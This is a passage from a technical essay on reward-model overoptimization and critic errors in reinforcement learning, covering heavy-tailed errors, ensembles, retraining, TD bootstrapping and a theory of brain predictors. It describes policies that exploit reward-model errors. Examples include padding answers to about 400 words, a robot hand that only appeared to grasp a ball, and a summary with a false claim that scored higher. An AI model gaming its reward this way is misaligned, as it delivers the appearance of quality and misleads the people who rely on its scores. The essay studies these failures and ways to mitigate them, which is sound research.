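When errors are twice as spread out as quality, quality makes up one fifth of the score on average, and the best of 100 has a score of about 5.6 and a quality of 1.12. This share is never negative, so choosing a higher score doesn't lower the expected quality. Gao and colleagues give this formula and also conclude that their proxies must have had some other kind of error, since their gold rewards fell.

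### Rare, enormous errors

One candidate is a heavy-tailed error. The probability that such an error exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, so extreme values are rare but not negligible. Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves an extreme version of this law for heavy-tailed errors.

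Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³. One answer in a billion then has an error above 1,000. Errors above 1,000 average 1,500, so a policy that writes such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 15. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.15. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers, the average score still rises by about 15, but the divergence drops to about 0.0003. The penalty on divergence therefore hardly restrains this policy, though 99% or more of its answers are no better than before. If the errors were normally distributed, writing answers with errors above 1,000 1% of the time would raise the divergence to about 5,000.

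Selection by score fails in a similar way. If errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, an extremely high score almost always comes from one enormous error, so the average quality of the selected answers returns to that of a random answer as the required score rises. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty instead raises quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound.

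The researchers looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for a chatbot's answers looked roughly normally distributed. On random strings of text, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. If a policy answered with the best string they found 1% of the time, its divergence would be 13.35 and its score would rise by less than 0.03, so exploiting the string would not be worthwhile. A stronger search might find strings that the model overrates more, but the evidence so far favors light tails.

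Heavy tails in the error also can't explain a fall in quality below the starting level. If the error is independent of quality, a better answer is at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given score, so selecting by score can become useless but can't do worse than picking at random.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Quality can fall below its starting level only if the reward model's errors depend on features of the answer. In the example of answer length, the error grows with every word past 150, and the policy can add words at will. Optimization therefore steadily pushes the policy toward longer answers, where the model is more wrong, as well as picking out lucky errors. Gao and colleagues think that failures of this kind on answers outside the training data mostly account for β. They had also seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred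 short ones.

Errors can do damage even if they are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which quality is standard normal, answers with a quality between −1 and 1 get errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers get exact scores. If we accept only answers that score at least 1, their average quality is about 0.74. It falls to 0.57 with a minimum score of 2 and 0.34 with a minimum of 3. Excellent answers can score high only through their quality, but some of the many mediocre answers score high because of large positive errors. As the minimum rises from 1 to 3, these mediocre answers make up a growing share of those accepted.

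Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold-model experiment to dependence between error and quality, since the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They add that OpenAI's models might have had heavier tails than the open ones, which nobody outside the company could check. The dependence explanation seems better because it accounts for both a fall below the starting level and the length problem. It also suggests checking, for any learned predictor, whether the policy controls the features that the predictor gets wrong.

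### How much more data can buy

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed to the policy, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. If the answers' qualities are independent and normally distributed, the best anyone can do with the comparisons is find the best of those 2M, which lies about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. The allowed divergence, K, sets a second limit of √(2K) standard deviations, and the lower of the two applies. Both limits hold however one trains the reward model.

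The limit on the gain rises slowly with the amount of data because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. If every answer in the data were relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons would limit the gain to about 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 would limit it to about 5.2, so 500 times as much data would raise the limit by about 37%. The allowed divergence should also grow with log M, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in data. Allowing less divergence would leave some of the information in the data unused, while allowing more would risk overoptimization.

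Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward it could deliver. For the smallest proxy, a gain proportional to √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But plain log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √log M fit better by a small but statistically significant margin. The experiment therefore strongly supports roughly logarithmic growth, but supports the square root less firmly.

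The researchers also enlarged the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results don't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied ones. They used best-of-n and a calculation that gives more weight to high-scoring answers, as an ideal RL policy with a KL penalty would, but did not train any policy by RL. Their formula describes the height of the peak but not how steeply quality falls after it, so it extends the 2022 formulas without replacing them.

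### Averaging over several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores developers combine. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores:

- the mean of the five;
- the lowest of the five;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalizes disagreement.

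Suppose four reward models give an answer a score of 3 and a fifth mistakenly gives it 8. Taking the mean gives 4, so a policy can still gain from the faulty model's error. Taking the lowest score gives 3. Subtracting the variance, which is also 4, from the mean after multiplying it by 0.5, the value the researchers used for best-of-n, gives 2. The last two rules are cautious in the same way as the pessimistic critics of offline reinforcement learning.

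The set-up followed the 2022 experiment, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of up to 1.3 billion. In some tests the researchers also flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. When best-of-n chose from up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious rule showed any overoptimization, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. The ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

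Overoptimization was harder to control in RL. The cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it until the researchers added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which didn't noticeably reduce performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, they needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then performed much worse. A KL penalty can therefore prevent overoptimization by itself, but only by stopping the policy from improving much. When combined with an ensemble, the penalty can be weak enough that the policy keeps most of its improvement.

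Like critics trained on the same recordings, these five models can share mistakes, because they were trained on the same labels and started from the same pretrained network. If all five had learned that longer answers are better, even the lowest of their scores would be higher for padded answers. The tests also stopped at 12,500 answers and, for most RL runs, 3,000 training steps, so they can't rule out a decline under stronger optimization.

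### Retraining as the policy moves

Another approach is to update the reward model along with the policy. The direct way is to collect new human comparisons of the current policy's answers. Gao and colleagues calculated what this might achieve if developers divide the training into k equal rounds and collect fresh labels for each. If α and β stay the same throughout, and the distances covered in each round add up, the final gold reward rises by

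β d log k

Four rounds would add about 1.4βd according to their formula. They did not test this prediction, and it must fail at some point as k grows. Fresh labels are also expensive.

Ackermann and colleagues tried to get part of the benefit using the old labels. Their method retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, weighting each pair by the probability that the current policy would write both answers divided by the probability that the starting policy would. This importance weighting makes pairs that resemble the current policy's answers count more. The method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, since the retrained reward model should be most accurate on answers like that policy's.

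On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, with three random seeds, ordinary RL produced summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Three rounds of the new method raised this to 73.6%. For chatbot answers the gains were smaller, for example from 66.1% to 69.5% with one model. The researchers also took the summarization method apart, using a single seed:

| Training method | Wins against reference summaries |
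|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 59.6% |
| Ordinary RL, with critic and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| Ordinary RL, with KL penalty measured from a later policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

The full method gained 12 percentage points, about 8 of which could be gained without retraining the reward model. Moving the penalty's reference point lets the policy change more, but just lowering the penalty's coefficient did not work as well as the full method.

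It is also unclear how much the weights contributed. Exact weights vary so much that a few pairs would dominate the training, so they were flattened by raising them to the power of 0.001. A pair that the current policy is a million times less likely to write then keeps about 99% of its weight. Probabilities of whole answers can change by much more than that, so the weights did differ, but probably not by much. The comparison didn't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would have isolated their effect. Weighting also can't add information about kinds of answers that are missing from the original data. If nobody compared 400-word answers, the retrained model still has to extrapolate to them.

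### Are gold models a fair test?

The gold model in all of these measurements is itself a learned reward model with its own errors, so its scores may stop matching human judgment when a policy moves far from ordinary answers. Ackermann and colleagues print a sample output in which the policy summarizes a post about a dog that ate chocolate. The summary claims that the writer's desk is destroyed, but the post only describes the desk's contents as knocked around. The gold model still scored this summary higher (−9.43) than the reference summary (−12.7).

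The usual defence is that the experiments test how a policy scores on a complicated standard when it is optimized against a smaller, learned imitation of that standard. The gold reward is the truth by definition, so the gold model doesn't need to match human taste. The same pattern also appeared with different standards. Coste and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with a gold model trained on human preferences. When Ackermann and colleagues replaced their gold model with the chatbot GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, their method again beat ordinary RL, by 70.4% to 57.0%.

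These judges are still language models, and evidence from people is more limited. Earlier RLHF studies, including work by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues (2020) on summaries, reported overoptimization, though Coste and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. The human labels were wrong in that case, and a gold-model experiment can't detect such a failure because it treats the labels as correct.

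The pattern, in which quality rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing, is therefore much better established than any particular value of α, β or the best KL divergence. The gold-model results may also be too optimistic. Gold and proxy models often have similar architectures and training data, so they can share mistakes, and when a policy exploits a shared mistake, both scores rise.

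## Where do the two failures differ, and where do they coincide?

Whether a learner's own estimates form part of its training target is a separate question from whether anything selects inputs because they score highly. The usual contrast between the two failures, that a critic spoils its own training while a policy exploits a reward model, conflates these questions.

Suppose a camper trains a network to predict how many hours of sunshine are left in her holiday at each campsite. She could wait until the holiday ends and train the network on the measured hours. Or she could train it every evening on that day's sunshine plus its own estimate for the remaining days, which is bootstrapping. Under either method, she could stay at one campsite whatever the network predicts, or move to whichever of ten sites has the highest prediction. If she moves, she will tend to choose a site whose prediction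 was too high. She could also build the choice into the training, by using that day's sunshine plus the highest estimate among the sites she could move to the next day.

| | Nothing selects for high scores | Something selects for high scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Targets come from outside** | Plain supervised prediction | A reward model under optimization |
| **Targets include the learner's own estimates** | TD evaluation of a fixed policy | Q-learning and actor-critic training |

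In actor-critic training, a separate policy network (the actor) learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. This training has both the bootstrapping problem and the selection problem, as Q-learning does. The two-state critic whose weight grew to 2,200 had only the bootstrapping problem, because nothing in that example chose between actions, while the policy that padded its answers to 400 words had only the selection problem.

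A TD critic for a fixed policy and an optimized reward model differ on both questions, so either could explain any other difference between them. A network's place in the table can also change. For example, a reward model is an ordinary supervised predictor until someone starts using its scores to choose answers.

### One selection and repeated selection

Suppose developers use a reward model to pick the best of ten equally good answers, and its scores contain standard normal noise. The highest score is too high by 1.54 on average. Picking an answer doesn't change the reward model, so the average inflation is still 1.54 after a thousand prompts. If the highest score is instead used in a TD target with γ = 0.9, the inflation builds up to 13.9 over repeated updates. A single selection would inflate a score that much only if developers picked the best of roughly 10⁴³ answers.

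The error builds up only if the critic both selects the highest estimate and computes its targets from its own estimates. If it evaluates a fixed choice instead, the noise averages zero and the average error satisfies b = γb, whose only solution is 0. If it still selects the highest estimate but its targets come from outside, the 1.54 never enters the next target.

RL against a reward model also selects repeatedly, since every update moves the policy towards higher scores. But the reward model's score for any particular answer stays the same, and the policy finds answers where the model's error is larger. In Q-learning, the estimate for the same action can keep rising. A simple check is therefore to rescore the same set of inputs at intervals during training.

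However, the size of the overestimate doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it does. If every action's value is overestimated by 13.9, the agent still makes the same choices. But even a single selection can do serious damage if the scores systematically favor bad candidates.

### Holding the policy fixed

Three tests can help tell the failures apart in a failing system. The simplest is to stop changing the policy and see whether the error still grows. With an optimized reward model, the existing error remains but should stop growing, because the policy no longer moves towards answers that the model overrates. A TD critic's error can keep growing, as it did in the two-state example. In Q-learning, the tester also has to replace the maximum in the target with the value of the fixed policy's action, because otherwise the target still selects the highest-valued action.

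Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, ran a small experiment of this kind. An agent moves left or right along a chain of 15 states, each move succeeds 90% of the time, and reaching the last state earns a reward. The policy under evaluation always goes right. The researchers calculated its true values exactly and trained the same network in two ways:

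- In static regression, the targets were the true values, for states and actions drawn evenly from the whole chain.
- In bootstrapped training, the targets came from a slowly updated copy of the network, and the data were 500 moves by an agent that chose left or right at random.

They also varied how freely the network could change. A dense network could adjust all its weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes the hidden layers' random starting weights and learns only a correction to them, whose rank limits how many independent directions the weights can change in.

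With true values as targets, the dense network had the lowest final error. With bootstrapped targets, the low-rank networks were more accurate than the dense one, and the most restricted network, with a rank of 1, was the most accurate. Selection can't explain this reversal, because the policy never changed.

Bootstrapping may not be the whole explanation either, because the data changed along with the targets. The experiment didn't include training on true values for the same 500 recorded moves, which would have separated the two effects. It does show that a method can improve a network as a critic and make it worse as a supervised predictor. In larger tests on seven simulated walking and running tasks, LoRA raised the average return from 719.7 to 777.2 with a large critic, but made almost no difference with a smaller one (701.3 against 701.1).

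### Adding true labels

Another test is to collect true labels for the policy's current behavior and see which errors disappear. For a reward model, these labels would be new human comparisons of the policy's latest answers. A flexible enough model can then correct its scores for those answers, although the policy may later find others that the model overrates.

A true label for a critic could be either a full return or the real outcome of one step. In the one-step case, part of the target still comes from the critic's own estimate.

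The engine example shows the difference. The data included no replacements of high-mileage engines, and the critic overestimated the value of replacing one by 10. Suppose the owner now makes such a replacement and records the result. The new target uses the critic's estimate for a low-mileage engine, which is 8.18 too high, so the target is still 0.9 × 8.18 = 7.36 too high. If the critic completely refits its other estimates after each correction, the error shrinks by about 26% per round, falling from 10 to about 0.47 after ten rounds. If the target were the true average return, one correction would make the estimate right.

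If an error remains despite plentiful one-step data but disappears when the critic is trained on full returns, it comes from bootstrapping. If an error slowly fades once the data cover the policy's choices, it began with missing data, which can affect both critics and reward models. If an error remains after training on full returns or fresh comparisons, the network may be too simple or the labels may be wrong.

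### Lengthening the horizon

A reward model that scores each finished answer once makes one error per answer, while a TD critic's one-step errors add up along the chain of targets. An error that grows with the number of steps therefore suggests bootstrapping, unless the reward model scores every step, as some do. If such a model overrates each step by 0.1, its total for 100 steps is 10 too high, even if the system has no critic.

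To separate the two, we can split the critic's error into two parts:

critic's estimate − true return = (critic's estimate − sum of model scores) + (sum of model scores − true return)

The sum of model scores is the total reward that the reward model assigns over the policy's completed runs. If the true return is 50, the reward model's scores add up to 60, and the critic predicted 75, then 15 points of the error come from the critic and 10 from the reward model. Repeating the measurement on longer tasks shows which part grows.

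Errors in other learned parts also become more dangerous over longer horizons. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies learned transition models, which predict what situation follows an action. An agent that plans with such a model may prefer one policy when another is better in reality. The paper derives a safe horizon, the longest effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), at which no such reversal can exceed a chosen size ε in both the model and reality:

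½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Here δ is the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities, measured as total variation distance, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. If we tolerate reversals of up to 1 point of return, a model with δ = 0.01 is safe for 11 steps. Extending that to 101 steps requires δ = 0.0001, a model 100 times as accurate. These numbers don't carry over to a critic, which predicts returns instead of situations, but they show that a long horizon can amplify errors without any bootstrapping. The horizon test is therefore the least specific of the three.

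### A frozen critic can fail like a reward model

The same paper also gives a reason to expect overlap. It proves that if two ways of evaluating policies don't rank them identically, and neither rates all of them equally, then they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This holds for any set of policies that allows small changes of action probabilities in every direction. The same theorem covers both faulty reward functions and faulty transition models, but it doesn't determine how large the disagreement is or whether an optimizer will find it.

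Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, report a case in which selection did favor actions that a critic had overrated. They used robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of movements. For each task, they trained ten critics by TD learning on runs of the unchanged policy, then froze them. They scored each sequence by the critics' average minus half their standard deviation, a cautious rule like those used for reward model ensembles. At each decision, a best-of-n method sampled n sequences from the policy and executed the one with the highest score.

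With a policy called MolmoAct2, this was disastrous on all four groups of simulated tasks:

| Task group | Success without selection | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 16 | Predicted advantage, from best of 4 to best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.224 to 0.446 |
| Object | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.218 to 0.359 |
| Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.253 to 0.438 |
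| LIBERO-10 | 65.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.105 to 0.166 |

The predicted advantage is the winner's score minus the candidates' average score. Its rise is weak evidence on its own, because even if the scores were pure noise, the highest of 16 would exceed the average by more than the highest of 4. With normally distributed noise, the advantage would be about 1.7 times as large with 16 candidates as with 4, and here it was between 1.6 and 2.0 times as large. The collapse in success is much stronger evidence, because scores unrelated to quality would have left success about where it was without selection. The critics must therefore have systematically scored bad movements higher.

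Kim and colleagues checked that they hadn't reversed the ranking or loaded the wrong critic. They attribute the collapse to overoptimization of the kind that Gao and colleagues measured in reward models. The critics were trained on a limited set of runs, and selection favored unusual movements that the critics overrated. Repeated decisions probably made this worse. If a task takes 20 decisions and each has a 10% chance of ruining it, about 12% of attempts succeed.

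Bootstrapping may have produced some of the critics' errors, but the critics were frozen, so the selection couldn't affect their training. During use, they were in the same position as a reward model. When the researchers used the same critics only to slightly adjust movements as the policy generated them, the success rate rose by about one percentage point, perhaps because the movements stayed close to those in the data.

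Selection by a critic worked better with two other robot policies, each with its own critics. Best-of-n raised success by 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points on three of five task groups, left one unchanged and lowered one by 0.4, but the researchers had picked the best n for each group. They don't explain why MolmoAct2 was so much more vulnerable.

### A critic's remedy for a reward model's errors

If missing data can mislead critics and reward models in the same way, a remedy for one might help the other. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies an idea from offline reinforcement learning to reward model errors.

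A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token counts as an action. The researchers also trained their reward model to predict the next token in the answers it learned from, which gives a probability β(a | s) for each token a after the text s. They call a token supported if its probability is above zero. A standard network never outputs exactly zero, so in practice the method needs a small cutoff.

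The critic's target for a token then depends on whether it is supported:

- for a supported token, the usual r + γ × (average value of the next token under the policy)
- for an unsupported token, r_min / (1 − γ)

Here r_min is the lowest possible reward, so an unsupported token gets the value of receiving that reward forever. With r_min = −1 and γ = 0.9, this is −10. If the reward model gives a strange answer 8 points and an ordinary one 3, the policy would normally learn to write the strange one. But if that answer contains an unsupported token, the critic assigns the token a value of −10, and the policy learns to avoid it. BCQ also keeps unfamiliar actions out of a critic's targets, but it does so to prevent the critic's own extrapolation errors. In this method the reward model still mistakenly scores the strange answer 8, and the critic's low value for the token discourages the policy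 from writing that answer.

This update is provably a contraction when the critic stores exact values, so repeating it converges to a single stable solution. It also preserves the ordinary values of a policy that uses only supported tokens. KL penalties and cautious ensembles, by contrast, can lower the scores of familiar answers too.

To test the assumption, they collected answers generated during RL and paired each with the starting policy's answer to the same prompt. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs when the RL answer contained only supported tokens, but on 58.10% when it contained an unsupported token, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The share of answers with unsupported tokens rose during training.

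In the main experiment, the gold model had 8 billion parameters and the three proxies had between 774 million and 2.7 billion. Under most of the standard methods, including a KL penalty and two kinds of ensemble, the gold reward eventually fell while the proxy score rose. With the new method, both kept rising for every proxy, and the final gold reward was the highest of any method.

This is good evidence that extrapolation error is common to both failures. But the reward model also makes errors on familiar answers. It still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the supported pairs, and a policy could exploit those errors without using an unsupported token. The researchers also warn that an unfamiliar prompt may have no answer that the reward model can score reliably.

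### Both failures in one training run

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, commonly trains a critic to estimate, after each token, the score the reward model will give the finished answer. PPO uses these estimates to calculate each token's advantage, which is how much the final score, or a later estimate of it, exceeds the critic's estimate before that token. It then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely.

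*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) sets out the usual formula, which adds up the TD errors from each token onwards, δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

In language-model training, γ is commonly 1 and every r_t is zero except the last, which is the reward model's score R. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the calculation bootstraps. With λ = 0, the advantage of any token before the last is V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), so the policy learns to write whatever raises the critic's estimate and can exploit the critic's errors directly. With λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and the advantage is R − V(s_t), so the policy learns from the reward model's score and exploits the reward model's errors instead.

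Values of λ between 0 and 1 are common because they reduce noise, but in long answers they make early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic. With λ = 0.95, the final score has a weight of about 0.6% for a token 100 places before the end, and practically none for a token 1,000 places before it. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) bounds the resulting bias in the policy's updates in terms of λ and how far the critic is from the current policy's true values.

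*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) describes two adjustments. One raises λ for longer answers. If λ were 1 − 1/H for an answer of H tokens, for example, the final score would keep a weight of about 37% at the start of any long answer. The other trains the critic on full returns but uses a lower λ for the policy's updates. The critic's targets then don't include its own predictions, as with a supervised predictor, although the policy's updates still bootstrap from the critic.

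Developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, and *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces a bias in training on long reasoning to this practice. The reward model learned to score only finished answers, and it tends to give lower scores to less complete text. When it is used as a critic, its estimates therefore start too low and rise as the answer grows, so a token can appear to improve the answer just by making it longer. The remedy is to hold the policy fixed before RL begins and train the critic on full returns until its error is small. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that methods with such corrections clearly benefit from a critic on long reasoning tasks, although many developers now leave the critic out to save memory.

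Agents that act over many turns can be even more sensitive to critic errors. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a randomly initialized critic with no warm-up made the policy collapse immediately. When something like a system crash cuts a run short, the standard approach is to use the critic's estimate for the value of the missing steps. The paper instead set that value to zero. Zero was often wrong too, but its errors were predictable, and using it led to faster learning and more successes.

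Some critic errors come from neither bootstrapping nor selection. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) estimated the true values of unfinished answers by completing each one several times. These values changed sharply at some points in an answer, while the critic's estimates stayed comparatively flat. The paper attributes this flatness to the critic's loss, which implicitly penalizes variation, and to the many nearly identical updates from neighbouring tokens. Training the critic on only three well-separated points per answer reduced the flattening and improved the policy. Both causes could also affect a supervised predictor.

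Correcting one component can also make the other less accurate for a while. Suppose an answer deserves 2 points, the reward model gives it 5, and the critic predicts 7. More training on full returns would bring the critic down to 5, but the policy would still learn to write an answer that the reward model overrates by 3. If developers instead used new comparisons to correct the reward model's score to 2, the critic's error relative to that score would rise from 2 to 5, and the critic would have to relearn the values.

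## Where do brain predictors get their training signal?

In Steven Byrnes's theory, a brain predictor receives an outside signal only part of the time, so it works like a supervised predictor at some moments and like a TD critic at others. Byrnes last revised his description of the circuit in June 2026.

### A predictor with a switch

Byrnes adds a loop so that the short-term predictor can predict more than a fraction of a second ahead. The predictor's output goes to hardwired circuitry in the hypothalamus or brainstem. This circuitry sends out a signal that controls some part of the body and also returns to the predictor as its training signal.

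In his main example, the signal controls the production of digestive enzymes. The hardwired circuitry works like a switch with two positions:

- In defer-to-predictor mode, which is the usual position, the circuitry passes on whatever the predictor outputs. That output sets the production of enzymes and also comes back as the training signal.
- In override mode, the circuitry ignores the predictor and sends a signal of its own. It orders more enzymes if the animal is eating and has too few, and it stops production that has gone on for a long time without any food.

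Suppose the signal runs from 0 to 10, and the predictor moves its output halfway towards the target each time it learns. A young animal bites into its first cracker while the predictor's output is 0. The hardwired circuitry detects food and sends an override of 10. The predictor uses this 10 as the target for its output a moment earlier, when the cracker touched the animal's lips, so its output for that situation rises to 5.

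When the next cracker touches the lips, the predictor's output reaches 5. No food is in the mouth yet, so the circuitry uses the predictor's output, and production starts at 5. Byrnes compares this to a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the prediction causes the event it predicts. The 5 also becomes the target for the moment before, when the animal was lifting the cracker, so the output for lifting rises from 0 to 2.5. When the animal then bites, another override of 10 raises the output for touching the lips to 7.5.

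The robot's critic learned about squares farther from the charger in the same way. The target for a situation s, followed by a situation s′, is

override mode: R

defer-to-predictor mode: V(s′)

where R is the override signal and V(s′) is the predictor's next output. The basic model has no discounting, so after enough crackers the output approaches 10 at every moment from lifting to biting. If only 7 in 10 such episodes end with an override of 10 and the others end with an override of 0, the output settles around 7, where the upward and downward corrections balance.

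If the animal just looks at a cracker for a minute, neither the situation nor the output changes. The target then equals the output, so the predictor learns nothing. This is true whether the output is right or wrong, so the loop can preserve a mistaken prediction until an override corrects it. Byrnes explains one kind of exposure therapy for phobias this way.

Byrnes calls the circuit a toy model. He has worked through its behavior in his head but has not simulated it, and he expects real brains to use something closer to a weighted average of the two signals than to an all-or-nothing switch between them. With a weight of 0.2 on the hardwired signal, for example, 80% of the target would still come from the predictor's own estimate.

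### Walking upstairs for a sweater

The valence predictor has the same circuit. Suppose someone downstairs feels cold, thinks of a cozy sweater, and spends 30 seconds walking upstairs to get it. When they put it on, the warmth triggers a positive override from innate circuitry. During the walk, the circuitry gets no evidence that anything good is happening. But putting on sweaters has led to positive overrides before, so the valence predictor's guess is positive. The circuitry passes this guess on as the actual valence, and the person keeps climbing. If the valence were strongly negative, the person would drop the idea and think of something else.

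Valence therefore doesn't correspond to a single quantity in standard reinforcement learning. On the stairs it reflects how good the future is expected to be, like a value, but once the sweater is on it evaluates what is happening now, like a reward. Even then it is less external than the score of an Atari game, partly because other predictors can influence the innate circuits that issue the override.

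### The next override or the sum of rewards

A textbook critic's target, r + γV(s′), adds the reward to the discounted next estimate, while Byrnes's switch uses either the reward or the next estimate. His valence predictor therefore estimates the next override, whenever it comes, rather than the discounted sum of all future rewards.

Suppose a hike leads to a snack worth 2 points and then a view worth 10. Without discounting, a textbook critic values the start of the hike at 12. A predictor with a switch values it at 2 and counts the view only after the snack. In Go, where the only reward comes at the end, the two methods make the same predictions but need different signals for the earlier moves. A textbook critic receives a reward of 0 for each of those moves, while a predictor with a switch must receive no override, because an override of 0 would train it to predict 0 for the game.

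Byrnes thinks the brain is much closer to the switch than to the sum. His example is a stubbed toe that hurts for 20 seconds one time and 40 another. If each second of pain counts as −1, the sums are −20 and −40, but the next override is −1 both times. He doesn't think of the longer pain as twice as bad, and five minutes later he wouldn't remember which was which. This is weak evidence, because what people remember about a pain may differ from the signal that trained their predictors. A summing circuit could also produce the same target as the switch if its reward during an override were R − V(s′). Byrnes agrees that each method can reproduce the other if rewards may depend on values.

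Byrnes argues that people can plan even if the predictor ignores everything after the next override, because they can think about the later event directly. If someone knows that eating a jelly bean today means a monster will bite off their arm tomorrow, they think of the monster, and that thought makes the plan seem bad. Foresight then depends on the thought including the distant consequence, since the predictor doesn't add up consequences itself.

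### Long-lasting concepts and pauses in learning

One-step TD learning moves information back by one step per attempt. If a step takes 0.3 seconds, a prediction made ten minutes before lunch is 2,000 steps from the first bite. Byrnes estimates that a vacation planned a month ahead is about 10 million steps away, but people don't need 10 million vacations to learn to look forward to one.

Byrnes explains this by saying that some concepts stay active for a long time. The idea "I'm getting lunch" is active from the bus ride to the restaurant through the first bite. When the override comes, the predictor strengthens its connection from that idea. After a single lunch, the predictor's output is higher the next time the idea is active on a bus. If this makes production start too early, the override that stops production weakens the connection again, and the predictor has to rely more on other activity,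 such as activity caused by the sight of food.

This makes the predictor less like a critic than it would seem from the loop alone. Its output on the bus comes from a real override without passing through 2,000 intermediate estimates that could each add an error. But it still bootstraps whenever the situation changes without an override. How much it learns from each source depends on how long the relevant concepts last, which the toy model doesn't determine.

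Byrnes also thinks that the brain sometimes switches learning off. Suppose a student doing algebra considers taking the square root of both sides and gives the idea a valence of 3. A fifth of a second later, a phone alarm signals an unwelcome appointment with a valence of −4. Ordinary TD learning would lower the valence of taking the square root, though the appointment has nothing to do with algebra. Byrnes proposes that the learning rate briefly drops to zero in such cases. He calls this "TD learning with sporadic power outages" and suspects that it happens when cholinergic interneurons in the striatum pause their firing. These pauses in learning would also explain how people can leave a plan half finished and return to it later without having lost interest.

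### Valence and bodily reactions

Byrnes describes only the valence predictor as essentially a value function. Others predict bodily reactions such as goosebumps, crying or the release of cortisol, a stress hormone. A signal to release digestive enzymes is neither a reward nor a value, since the animal isn't trying to accumulate enzymes. The predictor of that signal may still learn by TD learning, which can produce a long-range forecast of any signal. A bodily predictor can therefore be trained the way a critic is, even though it doesn't play a critic's role in decisions.

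He also places the two kinds in different parts of the brain, with the valence predictor taking up much of the striatum and dozens to hundreds of bodily predictors occupying parts of the amygdala, the lateral septum and the nucleus accumbens shell. He says he doesn't have very solid evidence for the bodily predictors. Fruit flies provide some indirect support. According to Asterisk, they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning center called the mushroom body. This suggests that separate predictors with separate training signals evolved long ago, but not that any of them learn from their own output.

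Predictors can also differ in how often the hardwired circuitry defers to them. If it never defers to a predictor, that predictor is purely supervised and predicts only a fraction of a second ahead. If it regularly defers for ten minutes at a time, the predictor can learn to predict ten minutes ahead. A predictor of flinching might be almost purely supervised and the valence predictor far from it, so a single label probably wouldn't fit all brain predictors.

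Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay, told Dwarkesh Patel in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that part of the amygdala may contain a classifier for "Am I about to flinch?", which learns from whether a flinch follows. Such a classifier would be a supervised predictor. Marblestone mentioned dopamine only later, when they turned to reinforcement learning, as evidence that the brain learns value functions.

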